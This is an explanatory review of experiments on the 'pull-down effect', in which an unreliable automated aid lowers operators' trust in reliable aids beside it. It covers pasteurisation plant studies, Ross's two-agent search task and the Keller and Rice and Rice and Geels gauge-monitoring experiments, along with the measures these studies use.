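# The pull-down effect: how one unreliable automated aid changes trust in the reliable aids beside it

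## What the pull-down effect is and how experiments measure it

The pull-down effect occurs when an unreliable automated aid lowers a person's trust in a reliable aid beside it. Researchers also call it contagion. An aid is a device that gives an operator a recommendation or does part of the task, and its reliability is the percentage of events on which it is correct. Most of the experiments simulate industrial or military work, where one person often supervises several aids at once.

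An operator might watch two gauges, each with its own aid that reports after every reading whether the gauge is in its normal range. The left aid is always correct, while the right aid is correct 70% of the time. The aids share no sensors or software, so the right aid's errors are no evidence about the left aid. An operator who tracked each aid's accuracy perfectly would soon accept the left aid's reports without checking the gauge, but would still check the right aid's. Real operators may let the right aid's errors make them doubt the left aid too. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) put 36 people in roughly this position and gave them a simulated drone flight to handle at the same time.

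### Trust, dependence and two kinds of error

The experiments measure trust in several ways. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much of this literature builds on, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from behaviour. Beliefs about an aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, while a badly overworked operator may follow an aid they don't much trust.

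The general word for the behaviour is dependence, which covers anything that shows use of an aid, such as agreeing with it or not bothering to check it. (Lee and See say "reliance" for this, but researchers who study alarms give that word a narrower meaning, explained below.)

Trust in an aid and dependence on it can change differently. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Dependence was the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the aid's answer. Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust ratings barely changed in either group,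 while dependence rose somewhat where the aid was improving and fell somewhat where it was getting worse. Neither change in dependence was statistically significant alone, though the difference between the groups was, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it is a good reason to be wary of any pull-down study that collects only ratings or only behaviour.

Dependence also takes two forms according to what the aid has just reported. With an aid that watches for problems, an operator can act when it reports one or take no action when it reports none. The aid can be wrong in either case, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real problem.

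| The aid's report | A problem exists | No problem exists | An operator who acts on the report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm | Compliance |
| Silence, or "no problem" | Miss | Correct all-clear | Reliance |

The terms compliance and reliance come from the psychologist Joachim Meyer, whose work on warnings includes *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. The distinction matters because a single reliability figure doesn't show which kind of error an aid makes. An aid that is right 70% of the time might give false alarms in the other 30% of cases, or it might miss real faults. False alarms give an operator reason to doubt the aid's alarms, while misses give reason to doubt that its silence means all is well. False alarms are the more common problem in practice. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*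 (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains that designers of safety systems set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, so most alarms are false and operators come to respond late or not at all.

An experiment can measure the pull-down effect by letting one aid make a single type of error and then observing how people treat the aids beside it. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, did this with one faulty aid among eight and measured compliance and reliance separately on the seven aids that never erred.

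A common measure of dependence is the agreement rate, the share of trials on which the operator's decision matches the aid's recommendation. Geels, Rice and colleagues used it in a task with four gauges in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011). The rate is easy to collect, but it can overstate dependence, especially on perfect aids. An operator who personally checks every gauge and reads it well will agree with a perfect aid almost every time without depending on it.

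Wiczorek and Meyer get round this by measuring people alone first. Their participants sorted products into intact and faulty by the length of bars in a picture, initially unaided and afterwards with a red or green cue. For each condition they calculated a cut-off, *c*, which expresses how reluctant the person is to call a product faulty:

*c* = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty products that the person rejects, and F is the share of intact products that the person rejects. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. A high cut-off, *c*, means that the person wants a lot of evidence before rejecting a product. Compliance is the unaided cut-off minus the cut-off under a red cue, and reliance is the cut-off under a green cue minus the unaided cut-off. Both are positive when the cues shift decisions in the direction they recommend, and neither counts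 agreement that would have happened without the cues.

A more direct method is to count how often the operator checks the raw information before accepting a recommendation. Even this measures only behaviour. Compliance and reliance also describe observable behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that neither implies trust as the cause.

### Two rival predictions

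Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's abilities and can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of those abilities and can lead to disuse, the rejection of automation that would have helped. They also define functional specificity, the degree to which a person has a separate level of trust for each part of a system. When it is low, the person has one level of trust that reflects the system as a whole.

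The two rival accounts of the two-gauge operator are the two ends of that scale. Under component-specific trust, the operator trusts each aid according to its own record, so errors by the right-hand aid reduce trust only in that aid. Under system-wide trust, the operator treats the aids as one system and has a single level of trust in it.

Under complete merging, the operator holds a single estimate of reliability for both aids, which must lie somewhere between their true reliabilities. If one aid is 100% reliable and the other 70%, simple averaging gives 85%, so the operator undertrusts the good aid by 15 points and overtrusts the bad one by 15. The overtrust distinguishes merging from general disillusionment with machines, which would lower trust in both aids.

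The literature uses "system-wide trust" in two senses. Keller and Rice mean that people combine their experience of all the aids into one overall value. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use a much weaker definition, under which any effect of one aid on trust in another counts, even if the operator still trusts the good aid more than the bad one. Because the term can describe either a drop of a few points or a total failure to tell the aids apart, readers need to check which one a study's data show.

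### Three comparisons

The cleanest design compares a mixed condition, which has at least one unreliable and one reliable aid, with an all-reliable control. In Shaw's *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified targets. In the mixed condition, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right, while in the control all four were always right. Participants could look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the identification without looking, so Shaw could measure verification as well as collect trust ratings. The three reliable drones perform identically in both conditions, so if people trust them less in the mixed one, the unreliable drone is the likely reason.

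Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, ran the same comparison as an online survey. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. For some, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and for the rest nothing went wrong. Everyone then rated five devices, including the masks, the autopilot and the landing gear, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). Ratings were lower in the group that imagined the failure, and a second survey about a rental car with a faulty fuel light gave the same pattern.

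There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The main statistical test pooled all five devices, including the failed masks, so it does not isolate the loss of trust in the other four. More importantly, the respondents knew nothing about how well those four worked. It might be quite sensible to doubt an autopilot of unknown quality when the masks on the same plane are faulty, since the airline may skimp on maintenance. It is stranger to doubt an aid that has been right a hundred times in a row, and the gauge and drone experiments test that case.

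A before-and-after comparison follows the same people as one aid becomes unreliable. Lopez and colleagues gave 82 students a simulated smart home with automated lighting in four rooms. All the lighting worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room lighting was right only 60% of the time while the other rooms stayed perfect. Participants rated their trust at the end of each stretch. Comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ones removes a lot of noise from differences between people. However, people may still be learning how good the aids are when the fault begins, so a later change in their ratings may have another cause. Lopez and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. A second group whose aids never failed would help to separate the two explanations.

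Comparing the good aid with the bad aid inside one system also cannot show whether the bad aid has lowered trust in the good one. That requires a control group whose aids are all reliable. Suppose operators in a mixed condition rate their trust in the good aid at 65 out of 100 and in the bad aid at 50. If operators in the control group also give the good aid 65, there is no pull-down and trust is component-specific. If they give it 80, the bad aid has lowered trust in the good one by 15 points. The gap between the two ratings in the mixed condition rules out complete merging, but not partial pull-down. Lopez and colleagues describe partial pull-down in earlier work with drones, where feedback on each drone's performance stopped participants from trusting all of them equally but did not stop one bad drone from lowering trust in the good ones.

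### A yardstick for the size of the effect

Studies use different scales, so it helps to have a single number for how far the good aid follows the bad one down. The following ratio is this reference's own and not a standard measure:

pull-down = (C − G) ÷ (C − B)

C is trust in a reliable aid in the all-reliable control. In the mixed condition, G is trust in the reliable aid and B is trust in the unreliable one. The top line is the reliable aid's loss of trust, and the bottom line is the unreliable aid's loss. Rice and colleagues calculated nearly the same quantity as the top line by subtracting each person's rating after the failure from the baseline group's average rating.

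With invented ratings of 80 for C, 65 for G and 50 for B, the good aid loses 15 points and the bad aid loses 30, so the pull-down is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no pull-down, and 1 means complete merging, with the operator trusting both aids equally. The ratio is negative if people trust the good aid more because a bad one is next to it, which is plausible, since a poor colleague can make a competent one look better. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reports a result near the top of the range from another survey, about falsely deployed oxygen masks, in which trust in most of the other devices dropped nearly as much as trust in the masks.

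The ratio measures how far trust in the two aids merges, not how much trust is lost. An operator who averages the aids' records of 100 and 70 and trusts both at 85 has a ratio of 1, although trust in the good aid has fallen by only 15 points. The ratio is also unstable when trust in the bad aid has barely fallen. Ratings of 80, 78 and 77 give 0.67, which looks large but reflects a loss of only two points for the good aid. If nobody noticed the errors, both losses are zero and the ratio is undefined. Studies should therefore report the raw losses beside the ratio. In a before-and-after study, the earlier rating of the good aid can stand in for C, subject to the reservation about time already made. Agreement rates can replace ratings if all three values are agreement rates.

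### What a fall in trust costs

The pull-down effect changes how people use the reliable aids as well as how they rate them on questionnaires. Lopez and colleagues report that in earlier experiments people responded more slowly to the reliable aids, verified them more and performed worse on the task. Checking an aid that is always right takes time without improving the decision, and overruling it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Wiczorek and Meyer note that people who second-guess an alarm system often do worse with it than the system would have done alone. Shaw is concerned about disuse, where an operator sets aside accurate drones because of one inaccurate drone and takes back work that the accurate ones were doing well. This uses up attention that the operator needs for other tasks, and freeing that attention is a large part of the reason for giving one person several drones.

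Pull-down is not always a mistake. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only while every subsystem works. An operator who stops using all of them as soon as one becomes unreliable may be doing what the designer would want.

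## Early tests: a pasteurisation plant and a two-agent search task

Some of the earliest experiments on trust in several automated devices at once used a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes Lee and Moray's 1992 version, in which participants ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. An operator who lost trust in one pump could run it manually and leave the rest on automatic. Experimenters can use a plant like this to distinguish component-specific trust from system-wide trust, provided that they measure trust in each part.

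John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a plant that had three automatic controllers. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. This finding concerns spread over time, not from one machine to another. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, summarises Lee and Moray's finding in more detail: trust was lowest when the fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

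In the dissertation's second experiment, operators rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A time-series model that combined these ratings with each person's general bias for or against automation explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. So an operator may switch a reliable pump to manual because they think they can run it better, even if they trust it as much as before.

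### Distrust inside the pump and outside it

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested directly whether distrust spreads. Their participants ran a pasteurisation plant, which Jieun Lee later rebuilt for a replication. In the rebuilt version, raw milk flows from a main vat through a pump to a heater, and a three-way valve sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk goes to waste, and colder milk returns to the main vat. The operator sets the heater's steam by hand, but can either set the pump rate or leave it to an automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, which shuts the plant down.

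All the faults were in the pump's control, its display or both. The control could be exact, deliver 10% more than the operator requested, or miss the target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2%. The display could be accurate, read 10% too high, or contain random error. Combining the three control settings with the three display settings gave nine versions of the plant. Jieun Lee's operators trained for at least eight sessions and then completed four runs on each version. After every run, they marked their trust in the pump as a whole, its response to commands and its display on separate 100-millimetre lines.

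Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent automatic component of the same plant or in other systems. The two functions were presumably the pump's control and its display. The independent component was probably the three-way valve, since Jieun Lee reports that the 1996 study found no significant effect for the valve.

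This is evidence for component-specific trust, as long as a component means a whole machine and not each job the machine does. Distrust may have spread within the pump partly because operators could not locate the fault. If an operator requests 20 litres a second and the display shows 22, the pump may be running fast or the display may be reading high, and the operator has no easy way to know which. In the replication, nine of the twelve operators noticed errors, but they could not tell control errors from display errors. The valve does a different job, so an operator has much less reason to blame it for a wrong flow rate.

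Despite the negative result for the independent component, a modest fall in trust could easily have gone undetected because the sample was small. Jieun Lee calls the replication's twelve participants an enlarged number, so the original had fewer. The ratings were sensitive, though. Muir and Moray report that any sign of incompetence reduced trust in the automation, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. If distrust had spread strongly to the rest of the plant, these ratings would probably have shown it.

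The ratings also correlated with behaviour. Operators used automation they trusted, took over from automation they distrusted, and monitored it more when they trusted it less. John Lee also found more frequent monitoring of untrusted automation in his fourth experiment.

### What the replications leave open

The rebuilt plant did not retest the most important result, because Jieun Lee asked operators to rate only the pump, as the valve had shown no effect in 1996. Three of the twelve operators let the main vat run out, which left nine in the analysis. Their overall trust in the pump was 83.0 out of 100 with an accurate display and 74.9 with random display error, a significant difference.

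The separate ratings of the pump's control and display showed no significant effects, so the replication did not clearly reproduce the spread of distrust within the pump either. With only nine people, the averages give no more than a hint of it. Across the three control settings, trust in the pump's control was about 7 points lower with random display error than with an accurate display, while trust in the display itself was only about 4 points lower.

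FORRT's replication atlas, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published studies, lists one replication of the 1996 paper and records it as failed. Muir and Moray had reported that overall trust depends first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. The listed replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), did not find faith to be the best predictor. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined the same question with the reprogrammed plant. Neither challenge is about whether distrust spreads between components.

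In the replication, Jieun Lee's participants kept the pump on automatic 63.9% of the time, against 11.67% in the original study. The original participants, who mostly ran the pump by hand, may have judged its automation differently from people who left it on, so the 1996 result may not hold for present-day users. Keller and Rice's gauge-monitoring experiment also led to the opposite conclusion, that trust is system-wide.

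### Two video feeds, two agents

The partners in these plants were all machines. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) used two process-control experiments to compare trust in automation with trust in a human partner. Operators working with a human allocated tasks partly according to how trustworthy they thought their partner found them, but operators working with automation showed no such effect. The experiments did not put a good partner beside a bad one, so they cannot show pull-down, but they do suggest that it might work differently among people than among machines.

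Ross (2008) tested that possibility in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*. Participants imagined that terrorists had released a chemical in an office building and that two ground robots were searching it. They watched a video feed from each robot and reported after every clip whether the room held a terrorist, a bomb or an unconscious civilian, or was empty. An agent beside each feed recommended an answer, which the participant could accept or ignore. Each feed had 60 trials, and the search took about ten minutes.

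Each agent was correct either 75% or 95% of the time, and Ross did not tell participants which. Some participants worked with two 75% agents, some with two 95% agents and some with one of each. Ross also varied what participants believed the agents were. A third of the participants heard that their teammates were two students who had done the study before, and saw a composite male face and a composite female face. Another third heard that the agents were two robots of the same type that used the same algorithm. The rest heard that the agents were two robots of different types, each with its own algorithm. In fact, all the recommendations were preprogrammed.

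The three reliability pairings and three cover stories made nine groups of about 33 people, and a control group that worked without agents brought the total to 329. Ross expected the least bias between the students, because people should see two humans as independent, and the most between robots of the same type. The prediction for robots makes sense, since an error by one robot is evidence about another that runs the same algorithm.

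Three pilot experiments prepared the task. The first set the pace of the clips and the second sorted them by difficulty. In the third, 140 people watched a single feed, either alone or with an aid at one of six reliability levels. People without an aid were right about 82% of the time. Ross wanted the bad agent to be less accurate than an unaided person and the good agent to be more accurate, and chose 75% for the bad one. People trusted only the 95% and 99% aids significantly more than the 75% aid. Ross chose 95% for the good agent because each agent would then make three errors over 60 trials, enough for one each on an easy, a moderate and a hard clip.

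This calibration did not carry over well to the main experiment. With two feeds to watch, participants' unaided accuracy dropped to 76.6%, so the "bad" agent was almost as good as they were. They also had to judge recommendations largely by what they had seen in the clips, and their own judgements were often wrong. A participant with 76.6% accuracy would agree with a 95% accurate agent on roughly 73% of trials and with a 75% accurate agent on roughly 59%, if their errors were unrelated. The two agents therefore seemed less different to participants than their true reliabilities suggest, which probably made any pull-down smaller.

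### What happened to the good agent

Participants rated their overall trust in each agent once, in the final questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 9. They also estimated what percentage of each agent's answers had been correct, but Ross based the analysis of bias on the trust rating and the agreement rate. The table compares agents that worked beside an equally reliable partner with agents in a mixed pair. The bottom two rows combine all three cover stories.

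| Agents, as participants understood them | Reliability | Trust, equal pair | Trust, mixed pair | Agreement, equal pair | Agreement, mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 95% | 6.65 | 7.21 | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Two students | 75% | 5.40 | 6.30 | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Two different robots | 95% | 7.34 | 6.64 | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Two different robots | 75% | 5.71 | 6.15 | 76.1% | 77.9% |
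| Two robots of the same type | 95% | 7.21 | 6.63 | 84.9% | 82.9% |
| Two robots of the same type | 75% | 5.63 | 5.67 | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| All | 95% | 7.07 | 6.84 | 84.7% | 83.0% |
| All | 75% | 5.59 | 6.03 | 76.5% | 76.5% |

When people worked with a mixed pair, their trust in the two agents partly converged. They still trusted the 95% agent significantly more than the 75% agent, but the gap was only 0.81 points, compared with 1.48 points between the groups that had two good agents and the groups that had two bad ones.

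Most of the convergence came from higher trust in the bad agent. Trust in the 75% agent was 0.44 points higher when its partner was good, which was significant on a one-tailed test (p = .04), though a two-tailed test would give about .09. Trust in the 95% agent was 0.23 points lower when its partner was bad, which was not significant. On the measure from the previous section, the pull-down is 0.23 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.22.

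Agreement rates showed a slightly different pattern from the ratings. People agreed with the 95% agent on 84.7% of trials when its partner was equally good and on 83.0% when its partner was bad. That drop is significant, but it amounts to about one trial in 60. Agreement with the 75% agent did not change. A bad partner therefore reduced agreement with the good agent more clearly than it reduced the good agent's ratings, while a good partner improved only the bad agent's ratings. Ross suggests that people may be more cautious in their actions than in their stated opinions, and also points out that people rated trust once, at the end, while agreement accumulated over the trials.

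### Robots pulled down, students lifted

Under both cover stories, good robots lost trust beside a bad one. The loss was 0.70 points when the robots were described as different and 0.58 when they were described as the same type, which gives pull-down ratios of about 0.59 and 0.38. Ross found only the first loss statistically significant. Even that result is a little uncertain, because an appendix to the dissertation gives the equal-pair rating as 7.20 instead of 7.34. With the lower figure, the loss is 0.56 points and the two-tailed p-value is about .10.

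Combining the two robot groups gives a steadier estimate. The published means and standard deviations imply an average loss of about 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.25, which would be unlikely if there were no pull-down among robots. There is no sign that a shared algorithm increased the loss. If anything, the loss was slightly larger when the robots were different, although participants then had less reason to treat one robot's error as evidence about the other.

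The good student instead gained 0.56 points beside a bad student. Ross attributes this to contrast, meaning that a strong performer looks better next to a weak one, and calls the rise significant in the discussion, although the test gave p = .16. Contrast should also have made the bad student look worse beside a good one, but the bad student gained 0.90 points (p = .009, one-tailed). Ross attributes that gain to association with the better student. Both explanations could be true, but it is awkward to need a different one for each student in a single group of 33 people.

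Participants in the comparison groups may also have just happened to give low ratings. They rated two 95% students only 6.65, although two 95% robots of either type were rated above 7. The good student's rating in the mixed pair, 7.21, is about the same as the good robots' ratings in equal pairs. Some participants also found the composite faces uncannily alike, which may have made them doubt that their teammates were real.

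Still, the difference in direction between students and robots is harder to dismiss than the rise for the good student alone. The gap between the students' gain and the robots' average loss is about 1.2 points, roughly two and a half standard errors. This runs contrary to the simple explanation that people feel less contagion between humans because they see them as separate individuals. Ross ranked the cover stories by the average size of the shifts, ignoring their direction, and on that measure the students showed the most bias and the robots of the same type the least. But the pull-down effect depends on direction, and only the robots show it on the trust ratings.

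Agreement with the good agent, however, fell by between one and two percentage points under all three cover stories, even for the good student, whom people said they trusted more. Ross found no significant effect of agent type on agreement, or interaction between agent type and reliability. Trust and agreement correlated at only .37 across the whole experiment. Only the questionnaire answers, and not participants' behaviour, support the claim that human teammates are immune to pull-down.

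The small drop in agreement reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on the feed with the 95% agent averaged about 83.5% when both agents were good and 82.4% when the other was bad. Both groups fell well short of the 95% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation from that agent. Reported workload did not differ between the groups, which Ross takes as a sign that people kept judging the clips for themselves however good their agents were. The clips always played, so participants could not save effort by leaving a trusted feed unchecked.

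### Agreement after an error

Ross also measured how often people agreed with an agent's next recommendation after it made a mistake. That next recommendation was always correct. A programming fault kept the 95% agents from making their planned errors on hard clips, so the main analysis covers only the 75% agents, which 198 people worked with.

The more obvious the error, the less often people agreed next time. After an obvious error, agreement with a student was significantly lower than with a robot from a same-type pair, and after a moderately obvious one it was lower than with either kind of robot. After errors on hard clips, people agreed with students no less than with robots. Ross had expected people to be more forgiving of humans. The dissertation suggests that a person who misses something obvious may seem careless, whereas a robot that does the same may seem to have a glitch. It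 also suggests that many participants may never have noticed the errors on hard clips, and so had no reason to judge students more harshly for them.

The type of error mattered too. Across all participants who had worked with agents, people agreed with the next recommendation 80% of the time after a false alarm and 95% after a miss. This may be because participants could more easily notice a false report of a bomb in an empty room than a missed bomb that they had also overlooked.

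All these figures describe reactions to the agent that had just erred. More direct evidence of pull-down would be a drop in agreement with the 95% agent on the trial after the other agent's mistake. Ross suggests that the bad agent's errors may have prompted people to disagree with the good one, but analysed post-error responses to each agent separately and did not test this.

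## Keller and Rice: two gauges, two aids and a tracking task

In the pasteurisation plant, distrust of the pump did not spread to the rest of the machinery. Keller and Rice reached the opposite conclusion with two aids that did the same job side by side, and later researchers usually trace the pull-down effect to their experiment. They presented it at an aviation psychology symposium in Dayton in 2009 and published it in the *Journal of General Psychology* as *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*. The article came out on 1 December 2009, though many later papers cite it as 2010. The symposium paper and the article describe the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

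### The task

The 36 participants did two tasks at once. One was pursuit tracking, which stood in for flying a drone. They tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved around the screen, which takes almost constant attention because the cursor soon drifts off target when the person looks away. The other task was to watch two gauges for system errors. Each gauge had its own aid that diagnosed the gauge's state, and participants could agree with the aid or ignore it.

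Rice and colleagues give the aids' reliability levels as 100%, 85% and 75%. They also say the follow-up study used misses instead of false alarms, which implies that the faulty aids here gave false alarms. An operator who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees a normal reading, so the mistake is easy to notice. In Ross's search task, too, people were less likely to agree with an agent after a false alarm than after a miss. An experiment with false alarms therefore has a good chance of showing pull-down.

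The faulty aids were still fairly reliable, however. Lopez and colleagues cite estimates that trust drops significantly once reliability falls to between 70% and 60%, and both reliability levels for the faulty aids were above that range. An aid that is right 85% of the time makes three mistakes in 20 readings. If participants treated it much like a perfect aid, they may have judged the two as a single system, or they may not have noticed much difference between them.

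### One value for two aids

Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system. This conclusion doesn't explain how people arrive at that single value. A conference paper from the same year, *How is the reliability of automated aids determined using system-wide trust?* (2009), addresses that question.

Operators might base their trust in every aid on the average of the aids' records, or on the worst aid's record alone. The table applies both rules to a perfect aid paired with an aid at each of the three levels, assuming that operators know the aids' true records.

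| Reliability of the two aids | Trust if component-specific | Trust if operators average | Trust if the worst aid decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 100 and 100 | 100 in both | 100 in both |
| 100% and 85% | 100 and 85 | 92.5 in both | 85 in both |
| 100% and 75% | 100 and 75 | 87.5 in both | 75 in both |

Whether operators average the two aids or judge both by the worse one, they trust both equally, so the pull-down ratio is 1. But the perfect aid loses twice as much trust when operators go by the worse aid, and the bad aid gains trust from a good neighbour only when they average. Ross's results fit averaging better, since the 75% agent received higher ratings beside a 95% partner.

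Researchers describe the gauge results in ways that imply different rules. Keller and Rice write that people combine their experience of the aids, which suggests something like averaging. Rice and colleagues write that once operators judge one aid unreliable, they treat all the others as unreliable, which is closer to judging every aid by the worst one. Lopez and colleagues describe only partial pull-down in the gauge studies, with the reliable aids losing less trust than the faulty one.

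The small sample is a reason to prefer the weakest of these claims. Complete merging means that people treat the two aids identically, and a small study is poor evidence that no difference exists. Even if all 36 participants had worked with a mixed pair, which is the most favourable case, a standard test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an average gap between the aids of half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller gap. Pull-down is easier to establish because it is a difference between conditions, but small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

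### What behaviour can show

Rice and colleagues point out that the original evidence for system-wide trust was behavioural, while their own came from surveys. A simple model of the agreement rate shows how misleading behavioural evidence can be.

Suppose an operator accepts an aid's report without looking on a share *d* of readings. On the rest, the operator ignores the aid and reads the gauge with accuracy *a*. If the aid has reliability *r*, and its mistakes are unrelated to the operator's, then:

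agreement rate = *d* + (1 − *d*) × [*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the operator and the aid independently reach the same answer, because either both are right or both are wrong.

Under complete merging, an operator might accept half of each aid's reports unchecked and read the gauges with 90% accuracy. The formula then gives an agreement rate of 95% with a perfect aid and 85% with a 75% reliable aid. An experimenter who compared these rates might conclude that the operator trusts the aids differently, although the operator treats them identically. The rates differ only because the less reliable aid is more often wrong when the operator checks.

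A comparison with an all-reliable control avoids this problem, but the agreement rate is not very sensitive to pull-down. If the unreliable aid leads the operator to accept 30% of the perfect aid's readings unchecked instead of 50%, agreement falls only from 95% to 93%. The drop of 1.7 percentage points in Ross's experiment may likewise understate how much people changed their approach to the good agent.

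### The workload objection

The tracking task makes the experiment more realistic but its results harder to interpret, because workload affects how people use aids regardless of what they think of the aids.

An operator might trust the perfect aid completely and distrust only its neighbour. Checking the neighbour's gauge means looking away from the tracking task, and glancing at the other gauge at the same time takes little extra effort. The operator may therefore check both gauges and respond more slowly to both. An experimenter would see less dependence on the perfect aid, as the pull-down effect predicts, even though the operator's trust in it had not fallen.

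A busier operator might do the reverse and accept both aids' reports because there is no time to check either. This too would look like merging, since the operator treats a good aid and a bad one alike. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people depend less on automation as it gets worse, but may continue to depend on it below about 75% reliability, even when they would do better to ignore it. Because this can happen without a better aid present, excessive dependence on the bad aid in a demanding dual task may result from workload rather than merging.

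A control group with two perfect aids does the same tracking, so tracking alone cannot explain a difference between the groups. But people with a bad aid also have to check its alarms, which is extra work the control group doesn't have. Trust ratings for each aid would help, as would a record of which gauges people looked at and when.

Workload might also make operators actually merge their trust in the two aids. Unless the experimenter provides feedback, an operator discovers a false alarm only by looking at the gauge. If an aid is 85% reliable and makes 20 reports, an operator who checks a random half of them will find 1.5 mistakes on average, and must then remember, while steering, which aid made them. People under this much pressure may form one vague impression of both aids, yet judge them separately when they have more time. Keller and Rice's conclusion would then correctly describe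 busy operators' trust, but not trust in general.

An average over a whole session can hide changes that come with practice. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people use an aid while they combined a tracking task with threat detection. Compliance, reliance and scores all rose significantly over the four quarters of the experiment as people gained experience. If operators learn to tell two aids apart only late in a session, the average will make their behaviour look more system-wide than it has become.

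The same objection applies to Bean, Rice and Keller's later experiment (2011) on the visual grouping of gauges, which also used a flight simulation. Lopez and colleagues report that system-wide trust led to worse performance with all the subsystems, regardless of their reliability. This is weak as independent evidence of pull-down, because on a perfect aid's gauge the agreement rate equals the operator's accuracy. Also, an operator who spends more time checking a bad aid may do worse on everything else, whether or not they have lost trust in the other aids.

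### Half the system

Rice and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of the original experiment. The small sample came from a single university, and with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system.

The number of aids matters a great deal if people average. With *n* aids, of which one has reliability *r* and the rest are perfect, averaging lowers trust in each perfect aid by:

(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

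If people average the aids, a 75% aid causes a loss of 12.5 points in a system of two, about 6 in a system of four and about 3 in a system of eight. Testing two aids is therefore a good way to detect the effect, but not to estimate its size in a cockpit or control room with dozens of instruments. If trust depends only on the worst aid, the loss is 25 points however many good aids there are. An experiment with more gauges can help to show which rule people follow, as well as whether the effect persists.

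The two aids were also very alike. Shaw describes Keller and Rice's result as a loss of trust in other "functionally similar" agents, and this similarity may explain much of the conflict with the plant studies. Lopez and colleagues argue that people learn how a system divides into parts from its interface and from using it, and that the complexity of the underlying software does not necessarily matter. An operator has little reason to think of two gauges with the same kind of aid as separate machines, but much more reason to think of a pump and a valve that way.

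## Four gauges, then eight: Rice and Geels, and Geels-Blair and colleagues

Keller and Rice's experiment left open whether the pull-down effect would persist in a system with more good aids, and whether it would occur if people had no tracking task to distract them. Rice and Geels (2010) studied both questions with four gauges. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, used eight gauges and compared faulty aids that raised false alarms with ones that missed failures.

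### Four gauges and no second task

In Rice and Geels's experiment, participants monitored four gauges for failures, with recommendations from four automated aids. Three aids were always right, and the fourth was right either 70% or 100% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed failures rather than raising false alarms. Participants had no drone to fly, so they could give the gauges their full attention. Rice and colleagues report that people still treated the aids as one system.

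All three changes should have weakened the effect. If people average reliability across the aids, extra good aids dilute the bad one's influence. Without a second task, people can pay more attention to which aid errs. Misses are easy to overlook because nothing draws the operator's eye to the gauge. The effect still occurred, so it doesn't depend on a one-to-one ratio of reliable to unreliable aids, a distracting second task or false alarms. But Rice and Geels changed all three together, so a comparison with the two-gauge study can't show how much each one matters.

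Dropping the tracking task removes most of the workload objection. An operator with an unreliable aid still has more to check than an operator without one, but no longer has to neglect tracking to do it.

The change also makes checking easy, so pull-down is harder to detect from the agreement rate. Participants with nothing else to do may read every gauge themselves, and a faulty aid elsewhere in the system might then not change how often they agree with the perfect ones. Pull-down can appear in the agreement rate only if some participants accept reports unchecked, or let an aid settle readings they are unsure of, and do so less when another aid is faulty.

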